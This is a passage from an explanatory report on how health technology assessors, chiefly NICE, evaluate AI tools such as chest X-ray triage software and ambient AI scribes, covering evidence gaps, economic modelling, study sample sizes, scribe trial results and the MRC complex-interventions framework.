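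### What NICE recommended for chest X-rays

A committee can recommend a product for routine use, allow it while the NHS collects more evidence, restrict it to research, or reject it. NICE restricted the X-ray software to research. Centres already using it could continue, with a clinician reviewing every image and a proper evaluation in place, but the money had to come from companies, research budgets or other non-core NHS funds. The committee thought some of the software could probably reduce delays, but it could not tell whether the benefits would outweigh risks such as missed cancers, unnecessary CT scans and extra work for the people reading the X-rays.

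NICE treats some AI differently. Healthcare Management's *NICE publishes guidance on use of AI* reported that NICE allowed the NHS to use four AI tools for finding fractures on X-rays during two years of evidence collection, provided that each had regulatory approval. In December 2026 a committee's draft guidance recommended five tools for finding prostate cancer earlier, according to Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026).

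NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays* made developers responsible for collecting and analysing the missing data. The committee also expected useful evidence from LungIMPACT, which has since found that prioritising X-rays did not lead to earlier CT scans or diagnoses. In 2023, the committee thought the software's most promising use was ruling out normal X-rays with high confidence so that staff could concentrate on the rest. In the one study that compared the software with clinicians, 97% of the X-rays the software cleared were truly normal, against 94% for clinicians. The committee feared that readers who knew the software had cleared an image would look at it less carefully.

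The guidance has hardly changed since. NICE last reviewed it in February 2025 and removed Red dot, which is no longer on sale in the UK. Red dot was the only product for which the committee had seen evidence of accuracy in detecting lung cancer. In June 2023, three months before the guidance appeared, the government had already announced a £21 million fund for AI diagnostics, with chest X-rays among its priorities. In September 2026 Good News For The UK's *Government invests £20m to roll out AI for NHS chest X-ray analysis* (2026) reported a further £20 million to put such software in every NHS trust in England by 2029. Digital Health's *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme* (2026) explained that ministers have also referred the topic to NICE for possible inclusion in the new national access programme, subject to further evidence. Hospitals may therefore have the software before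 NICE reassesses it.

### How much do effects on the service count?

European assessors have a checklist with a place for system-level effects. The HTA Core Model, which a network of European agencies called EUnetHTA developed, divides an assessment into nine domains:

- the health problem and current use of the technology
- the technology's description and technical characteristics
- safety
- clinical effectiveness
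- costs and economic evaluation
- ethical analysis
- organisational aspects
- patient and social aspects
- legal aspects

Under the organisational domain, assessors examine how a technology changes work processes and patient flow, what training it requires, whether it changes where care is given, and how managers and staff receive it. An assessor completing this domain for LungIMPACT would have had to ask whether the hospitals had spare CT appointments.

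In practice the organisational domain gets less attention than the clinical ones. EUnetHTA's version of the model for rapid assessments covers the first four domains in full and reduces the organisational, ethical, social and legal questions to a short checklist. The European Union's joint clinical assessments, which began in January 2025 with certain medicines, also cover only those four domains, and each country decides what to do about the rest. NICE considers costs, but normally only those that fall on the NHS and personal social services. If a tool shifts work to patients' relatives or to another public office, the standard calculation does not include that work.

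Assessors can also leave system-level effects out of their calculations even when they know about them. The chest X-ray committee worried that false alarms would overburden CT services. But the outside group's budget calculation covered only set-up costs and an annual subscription for 16,945 images. The group had found no study from which to estimate changes in the use of staff or scanners, so it left them out, which gives the same total as assuming there would be none.

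A small spillover can change the ICER substantially. In the invented example, 200 people without cancer had an extra CT scan. If those scans delayed other patients, and those patients lost one QALY in total, the net gain would fall from six QALYs to five and the ICER would rise from £22,000 to £26,400. A study of only the 10,000 people who had the X-rays would not detect that loss.

### Tools that keep changing

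The chest X-ray products at least did not change while the committee considered them, because they all used fixed algorithms. *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) covers tools that do change. Hill and colleagues wrote the report for NICE's Decision Support Unit, a group of academics whom NICE commissions to advise on methods, and NICE does not have to follow its advice. They reviewed 37 documents, 17 of them guidance, policy papers or frameworks, so much of what they report is expert opinion about what could go wrong.

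They argue that, for HTA, AI is "frontier" when nobody can separate its effects on care, costs and risk from the way a service sets it up and runs it, and when it can change meaningfully after a hospital starts using it. The term usually refers to the most capable models. Their main example is a "copilot" inside a hospital's electronic patient records that summarises histories and drafts notes. A locked tool that answers yes or no to one question about a chest X-ray would not normally qualify.

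The central difficulty is "intervention instability". An assessment assumes that hospitals will use the same product that was studied. But a copilot can change when the supplier updates the model, or when someone alters the documents it draws on, rewrites its instructions, loosens a safety control or moves its output to a different screen. Any of these changes can happen without a new version number. The same documentation assistant might draft notes for a clinician to edit and sign in one hospital, but fill in parts of the record, suggest follow-up and trigger further steps unless somebody stops it in another. A committee that had seen evidence only from the first hospital would know little about risk or workload in the second. Evidence can also go out of date after the committee has made its decision.

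Comparators are harder to choose too. Hill and colleagues criticise studies that test a tool on old records, or against another algorithm, when an NHS manager needs to know how it compares with the current service. Sometimes the current service already contains AI, because staff have started using general-purpose tools without permission. Suppose a new assistant cuts the time for a discharge letter from 15 minutes to five, but half the doctors already write theirs in nine minutes with a chatbot on their phones. The average saving is seven minutes, but an evaluator who assumes no one uses a chatbot will report ten. Hill and colleagues suggest that the practical choice in such cases may be between informal and supervised use, so NICE might have to specify the training and oversight a hospital needs before it adopts the tool.

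### Accuracy, knock-on effects and staff time

Hill and colleagues also describe a gap between accuracy and impact, the problem that arose in LungIMPACT. They want developers to show each link between a technical gain and a patient's health. For a tool that speeds up consultations, the developer would first measure the time saved, allowing for the time a clinician spends checking the output. The developer would then show that the service used that time to, for example, shorten waits, and estimate the QALYs that patients gained. The final figure would include the uncertainty at each link. This is the linked-evidence approach that the chest X-ray committee was prepared to accept, and it gets weaker with every link that rests on assumption.

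A tool can also change the service around it, which Hill and colleagues discuss as system-wide propagation. If it finds more cases or lowers the threshold for referral, other departments receive more work and some patients enter years of monitoring. The costs come early, while any health gains come later and often in a different budget. For this reason, Hill and colleagues think assessors should often compare whole pathways, particularly when an AI system takes over several steps.

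One example is a set of AI agents for virtual urgent care that takes a patient's history, writes the notes and proposes a diagnosis and treatment before a clinician reviews the case. Researchers tested it on 500 real consultations and found broad agreement with clinicians, but a study of that size can easily miss rare errors. If the system made a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 consultations on average, there would be about a 61% chance that none appeared in the 500.

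Many AI tools are meant to save staff time, and assessors can easily overstate the value of that time. The referral sorter, for example, frees 167 hours of nursing time a month. At £25 an hour, an economic model would record a saving of about £50,000 a year. But if 20 nurses share the work, each gains just over eight hours a month, in scattered half-minutes, and the hospital still pays the same 20 salaries.

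An economist can fairly argue that a nurse's hour has value even when no salary is saved, because she could spend it on something else useful. The value then lies in that other activity, so the evaluator has to find out what it was. Hill and colleagues say that saved time may produce no health gain unless it leads to something measurable, such as shorter waits, less burnout or fewer resignations. They also doubt that developers can establish this themselves, since each hospital may use the time differently. The committee therefore has to judge what a typical hospital would do with a few spare minutes.

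### Old difficulties, new ones and twelve recommendations

Most of these problems are old, as Hill and colleagues say. Assessors already knew that improving an intermediate measure may not improve health, that "usual care" varies between hospitals, and that results from specialist centres may not carry over to ordinary ones. They had learned from screening programmes that a good test can fail if staff misread the results or follow-up clinics have no room, and that finding more disease creates more work. They had also seen digital tools save time without reducing costs.

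Hill and colleagues consider change in the product itself distinctive to AI, since it leaves assessors unsure what they have assessed, how long the evidence will hold and which updates are large enough to matter. Assessors have faced similar problems before. Two hospitals may deliver the same redesigned service differently, and a medicine's value can change when a new treatment becomes available earlier in the pathway. With AI, the changes come more often and are harder to see.

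They make twelve recommendations to NICE and sort them by how easily it could adopt them. The numbers in brackets are theirs.

| Feasibility | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| High, in the near term | Publish the tool's purpose, limits and performance in different groups (4). Assess staff and AI together as the intervention (6). Justify the comparator at the scoping stage (9). Cover costs and uncertainty over the tool's whole life (11). |
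| Moderate, after some piloting | Tie guidance to a version, a set-up and a use, with agreed triggers for review (2). Add a short AI checklist (5). Analyse whether results will carry over to the NHS and plan UK data collection (8). Make conditional recommendations and keep the guidance up to date (12). |
| Lower, in the longer term | Specify exactly what system is under assessment (1). Require a plan for managing changes (3). Build up NICE's own expertise (7). Count the work and cost of buying, connecting, securing and maintaining the tool (10). |

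The ranking is Hill and colleagues' own judgement, and its order is a problem. Tying NICE guidance to a particular set-up is in the middle group, but NICE cannot easily do this until it has an agreed way of specifying a set-up, which is in the lowest group. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that many of the other recommendations depend on this specification. They rate it as hard because developers do not yet supply the information consistently. Horizon scans by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research found that trial records often omit key details of the algorithm, and that the underlying model was not named for many generative AI products.

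The proposals for review would require NICE to change its practice. Its technology appraisals often promised a review after a set period, but according to Hill and colleagues, NICE seldom carried one out, partly because it had more pressing work. It can also be hard to know that new evidence exists without a good deal of analysis. Hill and colleagues suggest a short list of changes that would always prompt a review, such as a new patient group or a tool that begins to act without a clinician's approval, along with signals from real use. Someone would still have to notice the change and tell NICE, and they recommend that contracts specify who.

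### What economic evaluations leave out

Published economic evaluations of AI have similar gaps. Hill and colleagues cite a 2022 review of medical imaging by Fasterholdt and colleagues, which found that rigorous comparative assessments were uncommon and that much of the literature was narrative or exploratory. They also draw on CHEERS-AI, a reporting checklist that health economists published in 2024 because evaluations often failed to explain how an AI system worked or how it changed patients' care. Without those details, readers cannot tell which costs the analysts counted.

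Adoption costs are easy to leave out because they don't appear in the price. A hospital has to connect the software to its records, train staff, check the output, respond to faults, test updates and keep the system secure, and most of this work continues as long as the software is in use. In the invented X-ray example, £80,000 covered only the software. If the hospital also spends £30,000 on a part-time member of staff to monitor it, the extra cost rises to £162,000 and the ICER rises from £22,000 to £27,000. At a threshold of £25,000, the net benefit falls from £18,000 to −£12,000, with no change in the software's accuracy.

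Two of the recommendations deal with these costs, but on different timescales. Hill and colleagues think NICE could soon ask for the cost of monitoring and governance over a tool's whole life. They consider accounting for the costs of buying, connecting and securing the tool a longer-term task, because those costs vary so much between hospitals. Using an average would be better than leaving them out, but it could understate the cost for a small hospital that has to build the connections from scratch.

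Long-term outcomes are missing for a different reason. Many AI tools are said to improve productivity or the organisation of work, so any effect on health is indirect and may take years to appear. For chest X-rays, NICE's external group could not find data even on time to diagnosis, which is a stand-in for survival. An evaluation that ends with the radiologist's report can show that a tool is accurate and quick, but it provides no QALYs for the denominator of the cost-effectiveness ratio.

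### Does AI need assessment domains of its own?

Some researchers want to add new domains to HTA for AI. Hill and colleagues report a 2024 study by Di Bidino and colleagues in which experts agreed that the core HTA models were not enough on their own, and ranked ethics and the ethical balance of benefits and harms alongside accuracy, patient safety and bias in the data. Boverhof and colleagues found that conventional frameworks say too little about continuous learning, explainability (whether people can understand why a tool gave its answer) and whether a tool works with other systems. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues argue that AI poses a distinctive challenge for HTA because people's interaction with it shapes the results, which makes ethical and social effects central to an assessment.

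The case for keeping the existing domains is that they already cover most of these subjects. The Core Model includes ethics, law, organisation and technical characteristics. In the chest X-ray assessment, the committee asked about the right patients, the right comparator and the time to diagnosis, but no studies had addressed these questions. A new domain for explainability would not have produced those studies. Hill and colleagues also warn that the growing number of separate frameworks leaves developers unsure what evidence to supply and assessors unsure which framework to use.

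Continuous learning is a better argument for a new approach. An assessor can record a tool's version under technical characteristics, but the Core Model describes a technology at the time of the assessment, and a copilot may have changed by the following month. Hill and colleagues propose a short annex to NICE's existing guidance. Manufacturers would report on bias, training, monitoring and who is responsible for what, while cybersecurity and data protection would be left to the bodies that already check them.

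## How can an effect be measured when it is spread thinly over a whole service?

An assessor of a tool's diffuse effects on a service first has to choose what to measure. Lilford, Chilton and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating policy and service interventions*, base this choice on where in the causal chain an intervention acts.

### Where an intervention enters the chain

Avedis Donabedian, who studied the quality of health care, described a chain from the structure of a service, through the process of care, to the outcome for the patient. Lilford and colleagues divide the process into generic, targeted and clinical levels. Together with structure, these make four points at which to intervene.

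| Level | What the intervention changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The structure of the service | More nurses per patient |
| Generic | How the whole organisation works | A yearly appraisal for all staff |
| Targeted | One particular part of care | A service that gets clot-busting drugs to stroke patients sooner |
| Clinical | A patient's treatment | The clot-busting drug |

An intervention can affect everything below it in the table. The drug can change only the patient's recovery. The faster stroke service changes when patients get the drug, which in turn affects their recovery. Appraisals could affect how well every employee does every part of the job, partly through morale, sickness absence and the time staff spend with each patient. The higher an intervention is in the table, the more tasks it may change, and its effect on each may be very small.

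A measure that stops staff misconnecting oxygen pipes in an operating theatre affects only the delivery of gas, but better staffing could make almost everything slightly more reliable. Lilford and colleagues cite an estimate that a patient in intensive care goes through an average of 178 clinical processes a day. No researcher can check all of these across a hospital, but together they affect a few outcomes, such as whether patients survive, how well they live afterwards and how satisfied they are. Hospitals already record deaths, and a death rate captures the net result if a change improves some tasks and worsens others.

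An outcome such as mortality is therefore the default primary end point for generic and policy interventions. The primary end point is the measure that determines how many patients a study needs and carries the most weight in its conclusions.

For a targeted intervention, measuring the process often needs fewer patients than measuring outcomes. Suppose staff carry out a safety step for 50% of patients, 20% of patients have a bad outcome, and a reminder raises use of the step to 70%. A study that counts how often staff carry out the step needs about 90 patients before the reminder and 90 after it. A study that counts bad outcomes needs about 330 in each period if every bad outcome comes from a missed step, and about 19,000 if missing the step accounts for only a quarter of the risk to the patients who miss it. Lilford and colleagues put the outcome study at about four times the size of the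 process study in the first case and more than 200 times in the second.

A study with fewer patients can cost more, because somebody may have to read case notes or watch staff to see whether they carried out the step. Researchers trying to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes into large veins, counted infections because watching staff would have been very expensive. They also expected a large fall in infections, and the fall was large.

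Under this classification, the X-ray software in LungIMPACT is a targeted intervention, so the researchers knew to look at the report, the scan and the diagnosis. A tool that drafts the notes for every consultation is generic.

### A worthwhile computing system with an undetectable effect

Lilford and colleagues give the example of a clinical computing system that costs £10 million a year in a hospital with 50,000 admissions, or £200 per patient. Suppose it saves two lives per 1,000 patients, and each person saved lives another five years in good health.

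- Cost for 1,000 patients: 1,000 × £200 = £200,000
- Health gained: 2 lives × 5 years = 10 healthy life years
- Cost per healthy life year: £200,000 / 10 = £20,000

Discounting, which gives less weight to later years, raises the figure to £21,500. That was still within NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold at the time, so the hospital should buy the system.

Now suppose that 10% of patients die before the hospital installs the system and 9.8% die afterwards. A simple before-and-after study needs *n* patients in each period:

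n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. By convention z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of detecting an effect when there is none to 5%, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The first term is 7.85, the second is 0.0900 + 0.0884 = 0.1784, and the denominator is 0.002² = 0.000004. This gives about 350,000 patients in each period, or 700,000 in all. The hospital would have to collect data for seven years before installing the system and seven years after.

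The formula divides by the square of the difference between the death rates, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. Saving two lives per 1,000 patients is also an ambitious target. Lilford and colleagues cite the Harvard Medical Practice Study, in which one in 400 inpatients died because of deficiencies in their care. Preventing half of those deaths would reduce mortality by 0.125 percentage points, and a study would need about 1.8 million patients to detect the change.

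A more realistic study would compare one year before deployment with one year after. With 50,000 patients in each year, it would have about an 18% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 9.8%. If the researchers observed exactly that fall, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 0.57 percentage points to a rise of 0.17. They would have to report no statistically significant effect, even though the system was worth its price.

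Lilford and colleagues warn against reading such a null result as evidence that the intervention does nothing. The study can still rule out large effects, since its interval excludes a fall of a full percentage point, or ten lives per 1,000 patients. If the hospital had paid £1,000 per patient, it would have needed an effect that large to break even, and the same null result would have been a good reason to stop paying.

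### Measuring something nearer the intervention

When patients' outcomes are too insensitive to show an effect, Lilford and colleagues recommend choosing a primary end point earlier in the causal chain. Their example is an online course that teaches all clinical staff about patient safety. Researchers might find that staff attended, liked the course and scored higher on a reliable questionnaire about safety culture. Those findings could justify continuing the course, especially if earlier studies linked culture to safety. The researchers should still record deaths and errors, in case the effect is larger than expected and so that later reviewers can pool the figures.

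Upstream measures may not predict outcomes, however. In LungIMPACT, reports came about 15% sooner, but patients did not get scans any earlier. Lilford and colleagues add that published studies probably exaggerate the link between culture or morale and patients' health, because positive results are more likely to be published.

In *Program Evaluation of Population- and System-Level Policies*, Walker, Fox and colleagues (2021) argue that effects on short-term surrogate outcomes are of limited value for decisions on their own. They describe a policy that charged some patients for care to reduce unnecessary use. Demand fell among the patients who paid, so the policy seemed to work. Further research found that doctors had responded by providing more care to other patients at the same practices.

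How far a hospital can rely on an upstream measure therefore depends on separate evidence linking that measure to patient outcomes. Trials have shown that clot-busting drugs work when patients get them in time, so a study of a stroke service can reasonably measure how many patients do. The link between staff morale and survival is much less certain.

### Modelling the chain and combining evidence

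An evaluator can instead use linked evidence, as NICE's chest X-ray committee was willing to do. *Economic analysis of service and delivery interventions in health care* (Sutton, Garfield-Birkbeck and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of England's New Medicine Service, in which pharmacists support people who have just started a medicine. A trial measured how much the service improved adherence, or taking the medicine as prescribed. The researchers then used models of each disease to estimate how better adherence would change patients' health and costs, so they did not have to wait years to observe strokes and heart attacks.

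Errors in the same direction multiply along the chain, and enthusiasts for an intervention tend to make such errors. If an evaluator overestimates each of four links by 25%, the final figure will be about 2.4 times the true value.

The website Concordance describes an NHS evaluation in which emergency clinicians at one London hospital saw 13.4% more patients per shift with an AI note-taking tool. The evaluation team scaled the results up to all 11,055 emergency clinicians in England and projected £658 million a year in "unlocked capacity", or nearly £60,000 per clinician. The projection holds only if the other hospitals match the pilot and have the beds, scanners and nurses to deal with the extra patients.

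A model is more convincing when it shows that an intervention can't be worth its cost. Lilford and colleagues cite an assessment of a programme that would have closed hospital wards in rotation for cleaning. The assessment used measurements of how quickly bacteria returned to cleaned surfaces and experts' opinions about the likely effect on infections. Even the most optimistic expert's estimate of the benefit was too small to justify the cost of closing the wards.

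Bayesian methods let an evaluator combine a model with a study that is too small to settle the question alone. The evaluator states a prior, the range of effects that seems plausible before the study, and then updates it with the new data. Each source counts in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error.

Suppose the hospital studies its computing system for a year on each side and finds one death fewer per 1,000 patients, with a standard error of 1.9. An optimist's model had predicted three lives saved per 1,000, with a standard deviation of one. The optimist's updated estimate is:

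(3 × 1 + 1 × 0.28) / (1 + 0.28) = 2.6 lives per 1,000

By this calculation, the system has a 74% chance of saving the two lives per 1,000 it needs to pay for itself. A sceptic who had expected it to save half a life per 1,000, with the same standard deviation, would now estimate 0.6 and give it a 6% chance of reaching two. The two estimates remain almost as far apart as before because the study of 100,000 patients carries only about a fifth of the weight in each.

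Bayesian analysis does not make a weak study stronger, but it does show a committee which assumption its decision depends on. Lilford and colleagues also value it because evaluators can include several kinds of evidence, such as staff interviews, and work out whether a larger study would be worth its cost.

### Comparing services that change at different times

Evaluators can sometimes estimate the effect on outcomes directly, without modelling the links, if a change reaches some places before others. Sutton and colleagues describe how researchers studied the reorganisation of stroke services in London and Manchester using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places that kept the old arrangement from the change in places that adopted the new one. For example, if deaths fall from 12% to 10% in a city that reorganised and from 12% to 11% elsewhere, the estimated effect is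 a reduction of one percentage point. A second team found that the reorganisation reduced deaths at a lower cost per patient, mainly because patients spent less time in hospital.

Routine records can supply the sample size that a single hospital lacks. Thirty hospitals of the size in the computing example admit 1.5 million patients a year, so a phased introduction across all of them would include more than 700,000 patients within months. However, patients in the same hospital share staff and habits, so each extra patient adds less information than the formula assumes. A large sample doesn't remove bias either. A mild winter or a new way of recording palliative care could change mortality by 0.2 points, the entire effect the study is looking for. Stroke services are easier to study because the intervention acts on one group of very ill patients.

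An effect is also hard to measure when the whole system is already improving, which Sutton and colleagues call a rising tide. They list three promising programmes that produced null results in these circumstances. The Safer Patients Initiative in the UK aimed to make hospitals safer, Matching Michigan aimed to reduce bloodstream infections, and the MERIT study tested emergency teams for patients who deteriorate on the ward. The comparison hospitals may have improved by adopting similar practices on their own. If so, the null result is a fair measure of the programme's extra value, but little evidence about whether the practices work.

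### AI note-taking tools as a test case

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. It affects each consultation slightly, so it raises the same problem as the computing system. Suppose a scribe costs £1 per consultation. At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, it is cost-effective if it adds at least one QALY per 20,000 consultations, or about 26 minutes of healthy life per consultation. No feasible trial could detect so small a health gain, so researchers have mostly measured time and burnout, which come earlier in the causal chain.

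The main trial, reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), ran for two months at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). It randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla or their usual way of writing notes. The time doctors spent on each note fell by 9.5% more with Nabla than in the control group (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%). According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users saved 41 seconds per note, but doctors without a scribe also saved 18. The scribe itself therefore saved about 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients.

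The estimated saving for DAX was 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% saving to a 5.9% increase. These results don't show that DAX does not work or that Nabla is better, because the two intervals overlap for savings between 1.8% and 9.4%. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, but the trial averages over all visits. If Nabla's whole saving came from the visits in which doctors used it, the saving in those visits would have been closer to 80 seconds per note.

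The second substantial trial took place at the University of Wisconsin. Afshar and Baumann assigned 66 practitioners to three groups that started using a scribe called Abridge at different times, according to their slides for *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The medical news site Consultant360 reports that the trial lasted 24 weeks. With the most extreme 0.5% of observations removed, practitioners spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day (interval 15 to 26 minutes). Work outside working hours fell by about 11 minutes, a drop that was not significant after similar trimming. The participants were volunteers willing to use the technology, and the median user had the scribe on for 71% of notes, so a hospital that gave scribes to everyone might save less time.

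Larger studies without randomisation give similar figures for time. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe. According to the review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours (interval 13.7 to 18.3), relative to the change among non-adopters. The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but it does not account for any unrecorded differences between adopters and non-adopters.

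Estimates from the pooled trials and small studies are much less certain. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, reports an effect on documentation time of −0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from −1.10 to 0.61, which includes both a very large saving and a substantial loss. Some trials are very small. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025) compared 25 clinicians who used DAX with 20 who did not.

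### Burnout falls more than time does

Both trials found some improvement in how clinicians felt. At UCLA, doctors rated their task load on a scale from 0 to 400. It fell by 39.9 points more with DAX than without a scribe (interval 7.9 to 71.9) and by 31.7 points more with Nabla, where the interval just included zero. Scores for work exhaustion and burnout also improved with both tools. Lukac and colleagues did not design the trial around these measures and say that larger trials need to confirm the results. In Wisconsin, where well-being was the primary end point, the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, but Afshar and Baumann planned the trial to detect a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller gain.

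| Study | Design | Documentation time | Burnout and related measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | 238 doctors, randomised, two months | 9.5% less per note with Nabla, no clear change with DAX | Improved on several scales |
| Wisconsin | 66 practitioners, randomised start dates, 24 weeks | About 20 minutes less per day | Exhaustion fell, fulfilment did not clearly rise |
| Five US centres | 8,581 clinicians, not randomised | 16 minutes less per eight scheduled hours | Not part of the figures above |
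| Six US health systems | 263 clinicians, no control group, 30 days | Less time after hours | Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% |

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the source of the last row, had no control group. This matters because doctors without a scribe also got faster in the UCLA trial.

Saved time does not seem to be the main reason for the change in burnout. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that researchers on the five-centre study think the modest savings they observed are unlikely to fully explain it. (EHR stands for electronic health record.) A randomised trial of a different tool supports this. Chin and colleagues gave some of 284 clinicians an AI summary of each patient's chart. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that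 the summaries saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter, yet task load fell by 27.4 points and burnout scores also improved. Users opened or otherwise interacted with only 14.2% of the summaries.

One explanation is that the tools make the work less tiring without making it much shorter. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, clinicians described lower stress and more attention to the patient. Another is that clinicians answer surveys more positively when they know they have received a new tool. Clinicians always know whether they are using a scribe, so these trials can't separate the two explanations. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 doctors that gives the second some support. In that study, 86.5% thought their documentation time had fallen, but their impressions had no overall relation to the change in their logged time.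 The paper also describes a matched comparison of 99 clinicians in which DAX users spent less time on each patient's record but significantly more time on records after hours.

### What the scribe trials could not detect

Neither trial was large enough to measure rare harm. Doctors in the UCLA trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", usually omissions or wrong pronouns, and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event. Doctors used a scribe in about 15,000 visits. If scribes caused serious harm in one visit out of 5,000, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing no case. At that rate, 200 patients would be seriously harmed in a million scribe visits a year. Even the 5% figure assumes somebody would have noticed the harm within two months and traced it to the note.

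Auditing the notes is a more sensitive test, because errors in notes are far more common than injuries. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Lancet Digital Health* review of 52 studies, four of them randomised trials. Few of the studies formally checked accuracy, and those that did found substantial error rates, with omissions a recurring problem. In Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann had a language model grade 7,966 notes, which scored an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, though a language model may overlook the mistakes that another one tends to make. In a separate study, clinicians comparing notes preferred those written by humans, if MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* (2026) summarises it fairly.

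Costs may also change outside the consultation. Wong (2026) reports that AI scribe use was associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes. Longer notes take every later reader more time, including staff who have no scribe, and a log of the author's time leaves this out. The University of California, San Francisco compared 698 doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, and reports a 5.8% rise in billed work among the adopters. This is extra revenue for the hospital and extra cost for the insurer, but patients may or may not have received more useful care. In Wisconsin, the number of practitioners with a virtual scribe fell from 250 to 35 as the AI spread, which reduced costs by $4.4 million. Counting only the minutes saved on notes would have missed the largest financial effect.

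The trials were also too short to show whether doctors become worse at writing or checking notes, whether clinics fill the saved time with extra appointments, or whether fewer doctors resign. UCLA Health says that longer studies at several institutions should measure the quality and cost of care. Some of this work can use data from finished trials. For example, ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* registers a further analysis of the UCLA trial that combines the two scribe groups to study patients' experience.

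A longer study would also have to deal with more updates to the scribe, which the supplier can make without notice. During their trial, Afshar and Baumann tracked daily measures of documentation and use over rolling two-week periods and looked for the cause of any significant shift.

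## How do evaluators follow a service as it adapts to a new tool?

When a daily measure shifts partway through a study, evaluators have to find out what changed. Staff may have found a new use for the tool or stopped trusting it, or the supplier may have updated it. Much of the method for investigating such changes comes from the UK Medical Research Council (MRC) framework for complex interventions. Researchers have revised it twice since 2000, each time giving more weight to the service around the intervention.

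### The Medical Research Council framework

The first version resembled the way companies develop a medicine. Researchers moved in a straight line from theory to modelling, an exploratory trial, a full randomised trial and long-term use. In *We Need to Talk About Complexity in Health Research*, Papoutsi, Shaw and colleagues (2020) recall that the first version's worked example was a specialised hospital stroke unit.

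The 2008 version replaced the linear sequence with a cycle. Ventura, Brovall and Smith (2022), in *Beyond effectiveness evaluation*, list its four stages as development, piloting and feasibility, effectiveness, and implementation, with loops that take researchers back to an earlier stage. One of their own projects shows why researchers may need to go back. By the time they came to evaluate the effects of a digital support tool for women with breast cancer, the Internet had made its CD-ROM obsolete.

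The meaning of "complex" also widened in 2008. Papoutsi and colleagues explain that, besides an intervention's interacting parts, researchers now considered how many people have to change their behaviour and how hard that is, how many groups or levels of an organisation take part, how much the outcomes vary, and how far staff may adapt the intervention. A chest X-ray tool with one simple function can score high on all of these.

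The 2021 version, by Skivington and colleagues, kept the four phases of developing or identifying an intervention, testing whether it is feasible, evaluating it and implementing it. The option of identifying an intervention suits AI because hospitals usually buy existing tools. After each phase, researchers can move to the next one, return to an earlier one, repeat the phase or stop. They revisit the same six core elements in every phase.

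| Core element | A question about a chest X-ray tool |
|---|---|
| Context | Who reads X-rays here, and how long do patients wait for a CT scan? |
| Programme theory | How should faster reading lead to earlier treatment? |
| Stakeholders | What do radiographers, GPs and patients need from the tool? |
| Key uncertainties | Which step is the hospital least sure about? |
| Refinement | Should the hospital change the cut-off or the people who see the alerts? |
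| Economic considerations | What does the tool cost, and what else could the money buy? |

Skivington and colleagues also describe four perspectives that researchers can take. From an efficacy perspective, they test whether the tool works under ideal conditions, such as a quiet room where readers go through a prepared set of X-rays. From an effectiveness perspective, they test whether it works in ordinary hospitals, as the LungIMPACT team did. From a theory-based perspective, they study how the tool works, for whom and in what circumstances. From a systems perspective, they study how the hospital and the tool change each other. All 11 studies that NICE's chest X-ray committee considered looked back at existing images, so they belong to the first perspective.

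### Writing a programme theory for one tool

Suppose a hospital buys software that marks suspicious chest X-rays and moves them to the front of the reading queue. A team writing the programme theory could start from the result the hospital wants, earlier treatment for people with lung cancer, and work backwards to the software. For each step, the team writes down what must be true for it to happen and how to check that.

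| Step | What has to be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The software moves suspicious X-rays to the front | It works with the hospital's reading list | Share of suspicious X-rays that reach the front |
| A radiographer reports them the same day | Somebody is on duty to read them | Time from X-ray to report, by hour and weekday |
| The patient has a CT scan within three days | The scanner has free appointments | Time from report to scan |
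| Treatment starts earlier | The clinic has room, and the patient attends | Time from scan to treatment |

Even rough estimates can show where the theory is weak. Suppose 90% of suspicious X-rays reach the front of the queue, staff report 60% of those the same day, and the scanner can take 30% of those patients within three days. About 16% of patients with a suspicious X-ray would then get an early scan. Moving every suspicious X-ray to the front would raise that share to 18%, while doubling the proportion scanned within three days to 60% would raise it to 32%, so the hospital would gain more from extra scanner time than from better software.

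The team should also write down how the tool could cause harm. A radiographer might look less closely at an X-ray that the software has not marked, or X-rays at the back of the queue might wait longer. Each possible harm needs its own measure, such as the number of cancers that readers missed on unmarked X-rays, so that the team does not collect data only on the benefits it hopes for.

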